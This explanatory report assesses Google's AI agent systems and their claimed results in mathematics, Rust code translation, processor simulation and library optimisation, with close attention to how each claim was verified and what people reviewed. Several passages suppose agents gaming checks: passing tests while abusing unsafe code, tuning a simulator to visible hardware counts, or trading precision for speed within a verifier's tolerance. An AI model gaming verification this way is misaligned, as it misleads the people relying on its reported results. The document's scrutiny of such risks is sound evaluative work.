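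Google's post most naturally means that Lean accepted a formal version of at least one of the two long proofs. Both are more than 40 pages long, so the page count doesn't show which. The note by Brenner and colleagues comes with files that Lin and colleagues call "proof artifacts", which may include Lean code. If Lean did accept one of the proofs, calling it a "draft" understates its status.

Two other Lean projects are easy to confuse with this one. Google DeepMind's *Claude's Cycles*, a page in a collection of conjectures written in Lean, states the puzzle formally and still lists the even case as open, though it no longer is. *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (2026) cites a Lean project by a programmer called aria1th on the same kind of grid. The cited version dates from 11 September, so that version cannot be what Google described in August.

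### Coresets: a better analysis of an old method

Lin and colleagues list five more results to which runs of Stellar Colosseum contributed. Two improve what a method can guarantee, and three establish limits that no method can beat. The bounds below omit constant factors and, for coresets, logarithmic factors too.

The first result concerns fitting a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent to a large set of data points. A strong coreset is a small, weighted selection of the points that gives almost the same total error as the full data for every possible plane, not just the best one. An analyst can therefore discard the rest of the data and still compare any planes.

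The size of the coreset depends on *k*, the dimension of what the analyst is fitting (2 for a plane); ε, the relative error allowed; and *p*, which sets how heavily distant points count. For *p* above 2, the best earlier bound was *k*^(*p*/2)/ε^*p* points, and the new bound is *k*^(*p*/2)/ε². If *p* is 4 and the allowed error is 10%, the factor that depends on ε falls from 10,000 to 100.

The method did not change. It still thins out the data in rounds, keeping each point with a certain probability. For *p* = 4, the old analysis showed that if *N* points enter a round, at most about (*k*/ε²)√*N* survive, so the bound stops shrinking at *k*²/ε⁴. The new analysis makes better use of the fact that no probability can be more than 1. This reduces the factor in front of √*N* to *k*/ε and the final bound to *k*²/ε². The improvement comes from a one-line inequality, that for any positive *y*, the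 smaller of 1 and *y*^(*p*/2) is never more than *y*.

The full paper, *Nearly Optimal Strong Coresets for ℓp Subspace Approximation* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026), also improves the bound for *p* between 1 and 2 from *k*/ε^(4/*p*) to *k*/ε². In most cases, no coreset can be much smaller than this new bound. The Stellar Colosseum paper credits the harness only with the result for *p* above 2. For those values of *p*, the best known lower bound is still smaller than the new upper bound by a factor of up to 1/ε.

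### Sparse least squares: a limit that depends on a hypothesis

Someone who wants to predict house prices may have thousands of measurements for each house but prefer a formula that uses only a few of them. Finding the best formula with *k* variables can take impractically long. A fast algorithm may therefore use more than *k* variables, as long as its squared error exceeds that of the best *k*-variable formula by at most a small chosen amount.

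Axiotis and Sviridenko published an algorithm in 2021 that needs about *k*κ variables. The number κ, the restricted condition number, is large when the effects of different variables are hard to tell apart. If *k* is 10 and κ is 100, the algorithm may use about 1,000 variables, while one that needed only *k*√κ would use about 100. Axiotis and Sviridenko conjectured that no fast algorithm can replace κ with √κ or any other fixed power of κ below 1. They had an example on which several known algorithms failed, but an undiscovered algorithm might have succeeded on it.

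Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026), in *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares*, prove the conjecture for problems of this kind, assuming the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis, which nobody has proved, is that no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish two kinds of network. In one kind, some small group of a given size has nearly all its links inside the group. In the other, every group of that size has nearly all its links to outsiders.

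The proof turns a network into a least-squares problem with one variable for each member. If the network contains a closed group, giving every member of that group the same value produces a small error with few variables. Otherwise, every solution of the permitted size has a clearly larger error. An algorithm that beat the conjectured limit could therefore distinguish networks that contain a closed group from those that don't.

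The hypothesis gives no information about groups above a certain size, but the algorithm may return one. The proof therefore divides the returned group into a core with relatively many internal links and a remainder. It then shows that the core must be small, because otherwise it would lead to a group of the kind the hypothesis forbids.

If the hypothesis is false, this proof does not establish that the limit exists, although the limit may exist anyway. A Lean proof would not remove this uncertainty, because the hypothesis would still be an assumption of the theorem.

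### Embeddings, quantization and running totals

Many search systems turn a query and a document into lists of numbers, called vectors, and score the match by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. Some systems give each document up to *m* vectors and use the best score among them, which keeps more detail but takes more computation. In *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity*, Jayaram, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how many entries a single vector would need to reproduce all those scores to within an error of ε.

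A known method needs about *m*^(1/ε²) entries, ignoring constants in the exponent. The earlier lower bound was (ε²*m*)^(1/ε), so for an error ε of 0.01, it was unknown whether the exponent is closer to 100 or 10,000. The new lower bound has an exponent of 1/ε^(2−2δ), where δ can be any fixed number above 0, so the true exponent is close to the larger figure. The new bound applies when ε is small and *m* is large enough compared with 1/ε.

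Both lower-bound proofs encode a logical function in the scores. The higher the degree of the polynomial needed to approximate the function, the longer the vectors must be. Jayaram's earlier proof used a function of about 1/ε² inputs that needs a degree of about 1/ε. The new proof uses one that needs a degree of nearly 1/ε². To encode this function, the proof adds a dummy vector to every document, which gives all the "false" inputs exactly the same score.

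The fourth result is about quantization, which stores each number in a vector with only a few bits, for example to compress an AI model. An earlier method mixed the vector's entries with a fast operation called a randomized Hadamard transform and then rounded them. To estimate inner products accurately, it also had to apply a second transform to the error left by the first rounding and round the result. The new method transforms and rounds only once. It adds random noise before rounding so that the errors average to zero, and the amounts added to any two entries are independent.

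For vectors with *d* entries and *b* bits per entry, the mean squared error of both methods is proportional to 1/(*d* × 4^*b*), so each extra bit per entry cuts the error to a quarter. The new method does not store the second round's data, and the constant in its proved error bound is about 5.93 times smaller.

The last of the five concerns running totals, such as a shop's total sales after each day. A matrix, or grid of numbers, can turn *n* daily figures into *n* totals. Each way of splitting this matrix into two simpler ones has a score, and lower is better. The best possible score affects how much memory some algorithms need for data that arrives continuously, and how accurately others can publish running counts without exposing individual records. For a million figures, an obvious split scores 1,000, the square root of *n*.

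A known split achieves about (log *n*)^1.5, or roughly 50 for a million figures if the constant is 1. The new result is that no split can get below about (log *n* / log log *n*)^1.5, which is roughly 12 on the same assumption. Lin and colleagues do not give the best earlier lower bound, so their summary shows how little room is left for a better split but not how much the harness narrowed the gap.

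### Who checked the five proofs

The papers on sparse least squares and embeddings both state that an automated system based on Gemini first obtained the proof, and that the authors then verified it and edited it for clarity. These authors know the subjects well. Jayaram, for example, proved the earlier lower bound for embeddings. But three of them, Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, also helped to build Stellar Colosseum, so they had an interest in the outcome.

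The coreset paper's abstract has no such statement, although Woodruff, one of its authors, also co-wrote the earlier result that it improves. For quantization and running totals, Lin and colleagues refer readers to separate papers for the proofs and do not describe a check. They do not mention a Lean proof for any of the five, although they note that OpenAI published one with each of the ten mathematical results it announced in August.

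The lack of Lean proofs matters less here than it would for the 75-page argument about Knuth's cycles. Specialists can check these papers by reading them, and the central step of the coresets proof takes only a few lines. A subtle error would be harder to spot in the other proofs, particularly the one for sparse least squares, where several constants must satisfy conditions at the same time.

### Repeating OpenAI's unit-distance result

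The mathematician Paul Erdős posed the geometry problem that Lin and colleagues gave the harness with its internet access turned off. He asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large *n*, the number of pairs in a suitable grid is *n* raised to a power slightly above 1, but the power falls towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can keep the power above 1 by a fixed amount as *n* grows.

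An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in 2026. A group of mathematicians then simplified and verified the model's argument, which shows that for infinitely many *n* the power can exceed 1 by a fixed amount.

Lin and colleagues ran the harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro. After 15 rounds of exploration, it had a 22-page draft with the same central approach as OpenAI's solution. Both use unramified towers, which are endless chains of number systems, each contained in the next. Lin and colleagues describe the draft as "pursuing" a bound with an explicit constant and do not report that anyone has verified it. The draft is better evidence that the harness can find the main idea than that it can complete the proof.

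Turning off the internet stops agents from looking up a solution, but not from recalling one from the model's training data. Lin and colleagues do not give a training cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the best evidence comes from dates. OpenAI's announcement, covered in The Rundown's *OpenAI cracks an 80-year math belief*, was public by 21 May 2026. Google was already comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with a newer model on 19 May, in its post about the operating system. Gemini 3.1 was also the basis of a research system that Google DeepMind presented in May, as described in The Rundown's *Google DeepMind’s AI co-mathematician*.

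The original version of Gemini 3.1 Pro was therefore almost certainly trained too early to have seen OpenAI's published solution, but Google could have updated the model later under the same name.

The people who set up the run are a more likely source of help, since they knew the conjecture was false. Lin and colleagues do not publish the wording of the task. A request for an arrangement with many unit distances would have steered the agents away from trying to prove Erdős right, as others had for years. It is also unclear how many runs there were, or who decided that 15 rounds were enough. None of this would have given the agents the number theory, so the run is still impressive for a model that was no longer Google's newest. But the task was easier than the one OpenAI's model faced, when nobody knew whether the conjecture was true.

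### Seven problems, and two accounts of the model

In August, Google said seven open problems had been solved. It named four: Knuth's cycles, sparse convex optimization, quantization and prefix-matrix factorizations (the running totals). The last three match results in the Stellar Colosseum paper. Adding coresets and embeddings brings the count to six, one short of Google's total.

It is unclear which problem Google counted as the seventh. The paper has seven items if the unit-distance run is included, but that problem was no longer open. Google may instead have counted the two rules for Knuth's cycles separately, or included a result that is not in the paper, which presents only a selection.

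The seven results also differ in how fully they solve their problems. The coreset and embedding results leave gaps between the upper and lower bounds, the limit for sparse least squares depends on a hypothesis, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already settled the existence question in Knuth's cycles. Most of the results are solid advances on questions that specialists had asked in print, but a mathematician would probably call the seven results progress rather than solutions.

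The two accounts also differ on which model produced the results. Google's post credits Antigravity with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Lin and colleagues write that the new research results came from the harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and mention 3.7 Flash only in connection with TCS-Bench. Even the 71% TCS-Bench score in Google's post came from choosing between the two models' proofs.

The paper is more likely to be right, because its authors ran the experiments and it names the model used for each set. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have done some of the later work, such as putting a proof into Lean, but Google has not said so. The mathematical results are therefore not yet evidence of what 3.7 Flash can do in a team.

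## What has it built in software and other sciences, and how was that checked?

Software is easier to check than a proof in ordinary English because a computer can run it. In the two largest projects from Google's November post, the agents translated existing programs into Rust, so they also had working originals to compare with. They worked under the Rewrite rules, which protect the original tests.

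| Project | Reported | Model | Size | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zircon, an operating-system kernel | November | Gemini 4 Argon | About 800,000 lines of Rust | The kernel's unit tests, and a start on real hardware | Passes all the tests and boots |
| libgav1, a video decoder | November | Gemini 4 Argon | About 170,000 lines of Rust | Comparison with the original's output, and later its speed | Identical output, 20–30% faster |
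| RISC-V processor simulator | August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not published | A start of the xv6 system, and cycle counts from real hardware | Boots, with 0.71% error |
| Changes to Eigen and ParlayHash | August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not published | Performance measurements, and acceptance by the libraries' maintainers | Both libraries took the changes |
| Small version of AlphaZero | May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Not published | A person can play against it | Playable, strength unknown |

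### Zircon: a kernel in two weeks

Zircon is the kernel of Fuchsia, an operating system that Google has shipped on its Nest Hub smart displays. It controls which parts of memory each program may use, so a fault in it can expose everything on the device. C++ makes it easy to read or overwrite the wrong memory by accident, and Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do so. Dariusz Hałas, writing in the Polish magazine iMagazine, repeats the industry's usual estimate that such errors in C and C++ cause about 70% of critical security holes. Rewriting old C and C++ code in Rust by hand has generally cost too much.

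Cornelißen reports that a quarter of Zircon was already in Rust. The agents turned the remaining C++ into about 800,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, and the result passes all the kernel's unit tests and boots on ARM hardware.

That is about 57,000 lines a day. One engineer reading 300 lines an hour would need 67 working weeks to read all the code, so confidence in the new kernel has to come largely from the tests.

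A unit test runs one small part of a program by itself. Passing all the unit tests is good evidence that the individual functions still do what they did in C++, at least in the cases that Zircon's engineers thought to test. Booting tests whether the parts work together, because a kernel starts only if they do. But a boot is short and follows much the same path every time.

Many of the worst kernel bugs depend on timing. For example, two processor cores might each need a page of memory when only one is free. If both check that the page is free before either takes it, two programs end up sharing it, and one can overwrite the other's data. A test on a single core would pass every time, and the kernel might boot thousands of times before anything went wrong. Rust forbids two cores from changing the same data without coordination, but its compiler would accept this code if each core locked the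 list of free pages for the check, unlocked it, and locked it again to take the page. Finding such a bug usually takes long runs under heavy load, and Cornelißen doesn't mention any such runs.

Hałas warns against confusing memory safety with correct logic, which the Rust compiler can't check. In Zircon, for example, a program needs a specific right for each thing it does with a block of memory. A translation that granted write access where the original granted only read access would still compile, but it would create a serious security hole.

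Rust also lets programmers turn off some of the compiler's protection in blocks marked "unsafe". A kernel needs some of these blocks to control the hardware, but a translation that used them everywhere could pass the same tests while losing much of the safety that justified the rewrite. Cornelißen doesn't say how much of the code is unsafe, though this is easy to count and would be more informative about the result than the total number of lines.

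Antipov (2026) reports in *Google родил терминатора для переписывания легаси*, for the Russian site SecurityLab, that Google first described the rewrite on 1 October. Google said then that the code goes through automatic and manual checks, emulation (running it on a software imitation of the device) and ordinary code review before production. Cornelißen doesn't say whether the new kernel has gone through all these steps, or whether any customer's device runs it. Antipov contrasts wholesale rewriting with the work on Google's Chromium browser, where developers are moving image decoders to Rust without rewriting the whole browser. That approach is slower, but it limits how much can break at once.

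The accounts from October and November also differ over the 800,000 lines. Hałas describes them as the C and C++ code to be replaced, while Cornelißen describes them as the resulting Rust code. Both may be right if the translation is about as long as the original. Neither Hałas nor Antipov mentions /teamwork, so it is unclear whether the two weeks include the work Google had already described in October.

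### libgav1: identical pictures at a quarter of the speed

libgav1 decodes AV1, a format for compressed video. The AV1 standard leaves a decoder almost no freedom in what picture to produce, so a program can compare the old and new versions bit by bit. This is a demanding check. One minute of high-definition video at 30 frames per second contains about 3.7 billion pixels, and a decoder builds most frames partly from earlier ones, so a small mistake tends to spread.

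The agents' translation, about 170,000 lines of Rust, matched the original exactly, but Cornelißen reports that the first version was four times slower. If the original took 15 milliseconds to decode a frame, for example, the first version would have taken 60. A video at 30 frames per second allows only 33 milliseconds per frame, so playback would have stuttered.

Google then gave the agents a speed target and profiling tools, which show where a program spends its time. The final version runs 20 to 30% faster than the original and about five times as fast as the agents' first version. Because Google added the tools and the target together, it is hard to know which mattered more. The tools let the agents find what was slow without guessing, and the target gave them a reason to keep going.

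Antipov described earlier work in which an agent running on Argon sped up an existing Rust version of libgav1. Video decoders rely heavily on SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, such as adding 16 pairs of pixel values in one step. Programmers often write these instructions by hand for each type of processor. The agent replaced 32,000 lines of this code with ordinary safe Rust that the compiler could turn into SIMD instructions itself. To do this, it repeatedly ran speed tests, studied the compiler's output, and rewrote the code. The new version was 2.7 times faster than before, produced identical video, and came close to the speed of the optimised C++.

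This was probably not the starting point Cornelißen describes. A version four times slower than the original would still run at only about two-thirds of the original's speed after a 2.7-fold improvement, which is hardly close. Hałas also says that people wrote the earlier Rust version. The November decoder may therefore have been a new translation, perhaps using what the agents had learned in October.

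The speed target gave the agents a second requirement to meet, but other qualities could still suffer, such as how the decoder handles damaged files. People open videos from strangers, and an attacker can build a file to exploit a decoder's bugs. Safe Rust prevents such a file from overwriting memory, but the decoder may still crash, and comparing pictures from valid videos wouldn't reveal this. The usual test is fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of randomly altered files. Cornelißen doesn't mention fuzzing, memory use, or whether engineers find the 170,000 lines easy to maintain.

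Google was also moving re2, a library for searching text, to Rust in October. Cornelißen reports no result for it.

### A simulated processor

The August projects ran on the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash. In one, Google had agents write a simulator for a RISC-V processor from scratch. RISC-V is a published set of instructions that any company can build a chip to run. The simulator is cycle-accurate, meaning it models both what a program computes and how many clock ticks it takes.

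The timing is hard to get right because the simulated processor runs instructions out of order. If one instruction has to wait 100 cycles for data from memory, the processor can run later instructions that don't need that data. The results must still be the same as if the instructions had run in their original order. A simulator that handled the waiting incorrectly could therefore produce the right results but get the timing badly wrong, so results and timing need separate checks.

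Google reports that the simulator boots xv6, MIT's small teaching operating system, as far as the shell, where a user can type commands. Booting runs many instructions, and an error in a common one would probably cause a crash. Booting is a much weaker test of instructions that xv6 rarely or never uses, such as those for floating-point arithmetic.

Professional chip designers use a stricter test. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on speeding up processor verification, explains that engineers run a new design in lockstep with a trusted reference model and give both the same input. If the results differ, the engineers can see where the fault first appears, whereas a boot may fail millions of instructions after the fault. Checking of various kinds takes up to 70 or 75% of chip development effort. Google doesn't say whether its agents used a reference model.

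To check the simulator's timing, Google compared it with real hardware and found an error of 0.71%, or 7,100 cycles on a program that takes a million. This is a very good result, and the agents couldn't alter the hardware they were compared against. Its significance depends on which programs Google measured, and the August post doesn't name them. If the figure is a difference between totals, an overestimate on one program could cancel an underestimate on another. Agents that could see the hardware's counts might also have adjusted the simulator until it matched them.

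### Changes that other people's projects accepted

Google also reports that changes by its agents "landed" in two open-source libraries, Eigen and ParlayHash, meaning that the libraries' maintainers added them to the main version of the code.

Eigen is a C++ library for vector and matrix calculations. The agents used SIMD instructions to add fast paths, which are special routines for common cases. Google gives no figure for the gain. ParlayHash, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is a hash table that many threads can use at once. A hash table lets a program look up an item quickly by its name or number. The agents doubled the rate at which ParlayHash can add new items and cut its memory use by 25%.

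Achieving both improvements at once is more impressive than achieving either alone, because a hash table can often gain speed by using more memory. With extra empty slots, fewer items are assigned to the same one. Google doesn't report whether lookup speed changed, and many programs do lookups far more often than insertions.

A maintainer can reject a change that passes every test. The new code might be hard to understand, help only one kind of processor, or save too little time to justify the work of maintaining it. Maintainers know their library's history and will have to deal with the bugs, so they have good reason to be careful. Once they accept a change, people with other compilers, processors and data start to use it, and some will report problems the original tests missed. Anyone can read the change, measure its speed, or check whether the maintainers later removed it.

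Acceptance doesn't prove that the code is correct. Maintainers may be short of time and rely on much the same tests as the contributor. They may also trust a contributor they know, and Google's engineers have long been among Eigen's main contributors, so its reviewers may not have been fully independent of Google. Google also doesn't say how many changes its agents proposed to these or other libraries, so we can't tell whether two acceptances is a good record.

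### Machine-learning engineering

In its May post, Google says that agents organized in the same way as the team that built the operating system also reproduced a small version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The agents wrote the training software, trained a neural network from scratch through self-play on groups of TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips), and built an app that lets people play against the trained network.

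Google makes the modest claims that this version is "light" and "playable", but a playable program can still lose to beginners. The post gives no rating or results against other programs, although 100 games against a known opponent would have been an easy and informative test. Google also says the work proved that such engineering can be done "at a fraction of the traditional cost", but doesn't give the cost.

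Google denies that the agents simply repeated code from their training, and points out that the software they wrote worked both in small local runs and on large groups of TPUs training on a 9×9 board. That is evidence of good engineering, but AlphaZero has been public for years and programmers have published many versions of it, some of which also run at very different scales.

The same agents built a photo editor, a messaging app and a collaboration platform. Google says these are usable starting points but fall short of commercial products in quality, scale and security.

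Rabanser, Kapoor and other outside researchers wrote that Google was misleading when it said the operating system, the best-known May project, came from a "single prompt", because the same post mentions many thousands of lines of prompts. Google can reply that those lines set up the team of agents and not the operating system, since it released the same setup for other tasks. The phrase still gives a poor idea of how much preparation the run needed.

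Google Research's November post lists machine-learning engineering among its fields and links to an Antigravity article on trillion-edge graphs and TPU kernels. A TPU kernel is a short program that performs one heavy calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on the chip. A verifier can time the kernel and compare its answers with those of a slower, trusted program, but it usually can't require identical bits as it can for libgav1. Computers round fractions after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The verifier therefore has to allow a small error, and an agent could make the kernel faster by calculating less precisely within that allowance.

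A graph here is a network of points joined by links, called edges. Storing two eight-byte numbers for each of a trillion edges takes 16 terabytes. At that size, checking the program's answer against a slow, exact calculation may be impractical. The same program can be checked this way on small graphs, but that wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only at full scale, such as a counter that overflows after four billion edges.

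### Why laboratory claims are harder to check

Google Research also names chemistry among the fields in which it has used /teamwork.

Running a program tests the actual product. The version of libgav1 that produced identical pictures is the same code people would install. For a claim about a new material or drug, a computer can usually test only a description of the substance, using approximations of the physics. To find out whether the claim is true, somebody has to make the substance and measure it, and there is usually no working original to compare it with. Some chemistry results, such as a faster way to do a standard calculation, are an exception because a program can check them much as it would check any other code.

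Measurements in a laboratory are also slow and noisy. Suppose agents propose a new catalyst that should raise a reaction's yield from the old catalyst's 60% to 65%, and that impurities and small temperature differences typically move the yield by five points between runs. A chemist would need about 16 runs with each catalyst to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. At one run a day, that takes about a month. Agents tuning a video decoder can repeat a speed test hundreds of times in an afternoon and try another idea as soon as one fails.

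Producing many candidates works well for software but makes this harder. At the same pace, giving 100 catalysts 16 runs each would take more than four years. The agents would first have to discard most of the catalysts by simulation, and if a simulation error led them to discard the best one, nobody would make it.

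## What do the human experts do?

Google Research writes that human experts took part in all the work it announced in November. Taking part could mean anything from suggesting a problem to supplying the central idea. People can contribute at five points, and each has a documented example, though not all the examples come from the November announcement or from /teamwork.

| Task | Documented example |
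|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Google's researchers chose a conjecture on which two of them had already published |
| Writing the specification | Researchers defined in Lean what each quantum program had to do |
| Choosing or building the verifier | Google used the unit tests that Zircon already had |
| Steering during the run | Google gave the libgav1 agents a speed target after a slow first version |
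| Judging the result | Reviewers rejected four of six changes that an agent proposed for Google's Agent Development Kit |

Cornelißen describes the verifiers and one instance of steering for the two Rust translations, but not who chose the projects or how much time people spent on them. It is also unclear how Google decided which results were new or important enough to announce. The fullest account of a collaboration comes from a mathematical proof published in September.

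### A conjecture about noisy messages

Suppose someone tosses several coins, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and sends the list over a noisy line that flips each digit with the same probability. The receiver wants to answer a yes-or-no question about the original list. In 2013, Courtade and Kumar asked which question the noisy list gives the most information about. They conjectured that no question does better than one that asks for a single digit.

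If the line flips 10% of the digits, the received list contains about 0.53 bits of information about any one original digit. (One full bit would settle a question whose two answers are equally likely.) The figure is lower for the majority of three digits, at 0.46 bits, even though taking a majority averages out some of the noise. It is 0.32 bits for whether two digits are the same.

Courtade and Kumar checked the conjecture numerically for lists of up to seven digits. Chen, Gohari and colleagues proved it for every length in *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026). Three of the seven authors work at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and the other four at Google.

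The CUHK researchers had published the basic method in 2025. They imagined the noise increasing gradually and tracked the receiver's uncertainty about the answer. They wanted to show that this uncertainty always grows at least as fast as it does for a single digit. To cover lists of every length, they split the possible lists into two halves by their last digit, which leaves two problems with one digit fewer. If a certain inequality between the halves and the whole holds, a proof for one length leads to a proof for the next. The inequality depends on only four numbers: the average probability of a "yes" and the average uncertainty in each half.

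The method also needs a well-chosen formula, called a Bellman function, for how fast the uncertainty must grow. The CUHK researchers proposed one that would settle the conjecture for balanced questions, which have equally many "yes" and "no" cases. They could not prove the inequality for this function, so they stated the inequality as their own conjecture and put a more general version in an appendix.

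### How the two teams joined, and who did what

Two Google researchers, Javanmard and Woodruff, were already working on the Courtade–Kumar conjecture. Gemini, running in Stellar Colosseum, found counterexamples to the general version of the inequality in the CUHK appendix, near the edge of the range that the four numbers can take. The counterexamples showed that the method needed stronger lower bounds, but they did not refute the inequality for balanced questions or the Courtade–Kumar conjecture itself.

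Google's team sent the counterexamples to the CUHK team, which responded with new bounds, and the exchange grew into a formal collaboration. The CUHK team then supplied a Bellman function for unbalanced questions too, which reduced the whole conjecture to an optimisation problem with 14 variables. The AI then led the work of dividing the range of possible values into regions and finding an argument or a calculation for each.

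Chen and colleagues credit AI with "the overwhelming majority of the novel ideas and results" in the paper, but they call both the human and AI contributions critical. The CUHK team provided one of the principal lower bounds directly and gave the model feedback throughout. In some phases, people had to choose the variables or identify which estimate would handle a remaining region. In others, such as the move from balanced to unbalanced questions, the model worked "entirely without human input". The Bellman function for unbalanced questions came from CUHK, so the model presumably worked alone only after receiving it.

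Counting ideas probably understates the human contribution. The proof contains many separate estimates, and the AI could have produced nearly all of them, but the CUHK method determined which ones were needed. However, that method had been public since February 2025, and the hard inequality at its centre was still unproved when Google's agents started on it.

A central part of the work took place in Stellar Colosseum, which outside users get as the Long Proof pattern. The agents were particularly good at searching through possible inequalities, finding difficult cases near the edges, and improving lower bounds that people had proposed. Google's own version has some collaboration features that the public one still lacks, so outside mathematicians can't yet work in quite the same way.

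Other people on the project worked with models from Anthropic and OpenAI and contributed further ideas, criticism and verification. Chen and colleagues don't say which ideas came from which model. The proof is therefore good evidence of what experts can do with several AI systems, but not of what Gemini or Long Proof can do alone.

### How the proof was checked

Much of the proof shows that some expression stays positive over a whole range of values. Testing sample points would leave gaps between them, so the programs use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if *x* is between 0 and 0.5, then *x*² is between 0 and 0.25, and 1 − *x* is between 0.5 and 1. Their sum, *x*² − *x* + 1, is therefore at least 0.5 for every *x* in the range. When a range is too wide to give a useful answer, the programs split it and try again.

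Checking one group of inequalities involved 45,425 small ranges and 317,975 comparisons. Chen and colleagues ran the same ranges independently at two levels of precision, equivalent to about 115 and 154 decimal digits. They did the same for another group with 22,086 records. This makes a rounding error very unlikely, but a mistake in a formula would probably produce the same wrong answer at both precisions. Some of the other computations were only partly rerun.

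Lean provides much stronger evidence. It accepted the entire proof, including the numerical parts, so readers don't have to trust the original programs. Someone still has to check that the formal theorem matches the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, but they don't have to read the paper and supplement, which total well over 100 pages. AI models helped write the Lean version, but that doesn't weaken the check.

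Vu Khac Ky and Tuan Tran also proved the conjecture, by a substantially different method, and the two groups coordinated to publish at the same time. Soon afterwards, Mahdavifar and Beirami shared another proof. They had directed AI systems that wrote its detailed derivations. The other proofs are further reason to believe the theorem, and they suggest that somebody would have proved it in 2026 without Google's agents.

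### An overnight run, and what reviewers rejected

Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but no program can decide whether a change to software is worth having. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a case where reviewers turned down most of the changes an agent proposed to Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework for building AI agents with about 205,000 lines of code. The engineers used Antigravity's /goal mode, which keeps one agent working until it has met a stated goal, instead of /teamwork, but people would have had much the same jobs with a team of agents.

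On the first attempt, the engineers told the model in one paragraph that ADK should add no noticeable delay to any agent, that its public interface should stay the same, and that each change should come with a test. The model found real bottlenecks within two hours, but it had no information about how the ADK team works. It subtly altered a public data format, missed some unusual cases, ran only 216 of the nearly 17,000 unit tests, and left its measurements out of the description of its changes.

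The engineers then wrote down their conventions, much as they would for a new colleague. They asked the model for a proposal that the maintainers would approve, and told it not to add the changes to the main code itself. The model worked for 11 hours without further human guidance and proposed six optimisations, which affected 32 files.

The reviewers accepted two changes. ADK used to copy a conversation's entire history before selecting the events it needed, and now it selects them first. It also now loads large packages only when a program needs them. These changes cut ADK's preparation time in long sessions by about 40% and the time to load ADK by 21%.

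The other four changes were rejected for something the existing tests don't measure, since the model had rerun all 16,892 tests before it stopped. Weale and colleagues write that the two accepted changes solved the main bottlenecks "cleanly", which suggests the reviewers wanted a clear gain without much added complexity. One of the rejected changes was probably a cache for programs in which several agents hand tasks to one another, because neither accepted change seems to involve a cache. A cache saves time by storing results for reuse, but it can return outdated results if the program doesn't clear it at the right moment. The model found a bug in this cache three minutes before the run ended, and a maintainer might reasonably have wondered whether there were others.

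### Is human checking the bottleneck?

Two useful changes are a good result for one night, but people had to review all six. If each review took an hour, one run would take up most of a reviewer's working day. A company that ran the model on 50 codebases every night would need about 50 reviewers, who would spend most of their time on changes they then rejected.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that science faces the same difficulty. Agents make ideas easy to produce, but testing them remains slow and expensive. In one of the essay's success stories, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's Co-Scientist agent how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first was the unpublished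 answer that his team had taken most of a decade to work out. But Penadés could recognise the right answer only because of those years of work. Another laboratory would still have had to do experiments to find out which of the five was right.

In mathematics, Thang Luong, who leads one of Google DeepMind's projects, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Lean can check that a proof is correct once somebody has formalised it, but it can't explain why the proof works or determine whether the theorem matters. Luong's colleague Alex Davies can imagine a future in which machines make the discoveries, while mathematicians work to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

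Google DeepMind says the gap between proposing ideas and testing them is widening in most other fields. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities, and a large number of new hypotheses will make the wait longer. Automated laboratories could help, but they are expensive, still at an early stage and suitable only for some fields. They also can't make cells grow faster or chemical reactions finish sooner.

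Most of this is a shortage of equipment and time, which more experts would not fix. Peer review is closer to having a shortage of experts. Scientists now use AI to write more and more papers and grant applications, so reviewers have more to read. They can also no longer rely on good writing as a sign of good work.

The need for human checking limits /teamwork more on some projects than on others. A program can compare every picture from the new libgav1 with the original's, so more candidates don't have to mean more work for people. An expert needs time to check a long proof in ordinary English, however quickly the agents wrote it. Even when a program can do all the checking, people still have to decide what is worth building or proving.

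### Deep Review

Google's partial answer is to use AI for more of the checking. On 14 October it released Deep Review, which looks for mathematical errors, logical gaps and unsupported claims in technical documents, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*. At the launch, Rajesh Jayaram of Google Research said that AI can now draft a paper almost "at the push of a button", while people's capacity to verify such work has stayed essentially fixed.

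Deep Review splits a document into sections and uses more computing power on the difficult ones. Agents examine the sections. Another agent then combines their findings and uses Google Search to look for objections the model may have made up. After 10 to 20 minutes, the user gets a list of major and minor problems, each attached to the relevant passage. Unlike the reviewers inside Stellar Colosseum, Deep Review works on documents from any source, including papers people wrote without AI.

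The tool grew out of the Paper Assistant Tool, which Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) presented in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*. Google offered the assistant to authors before the submission deadlines of four computer science conferences, and it commented on more than 15,000 manuscripts. For one conference, ICML, it reviewed about 4,500 papers in 13 days, which would take an expert about 18 years at one paper per working day.

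Torres (2026), in *No. 030*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, reports that the tool found 26 of the 29 known errors (89.7%) in a benchmark of 26 papers and missed three. A single Gemini prompt found 16. Because the benchmark has so few errors, the tool's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%.

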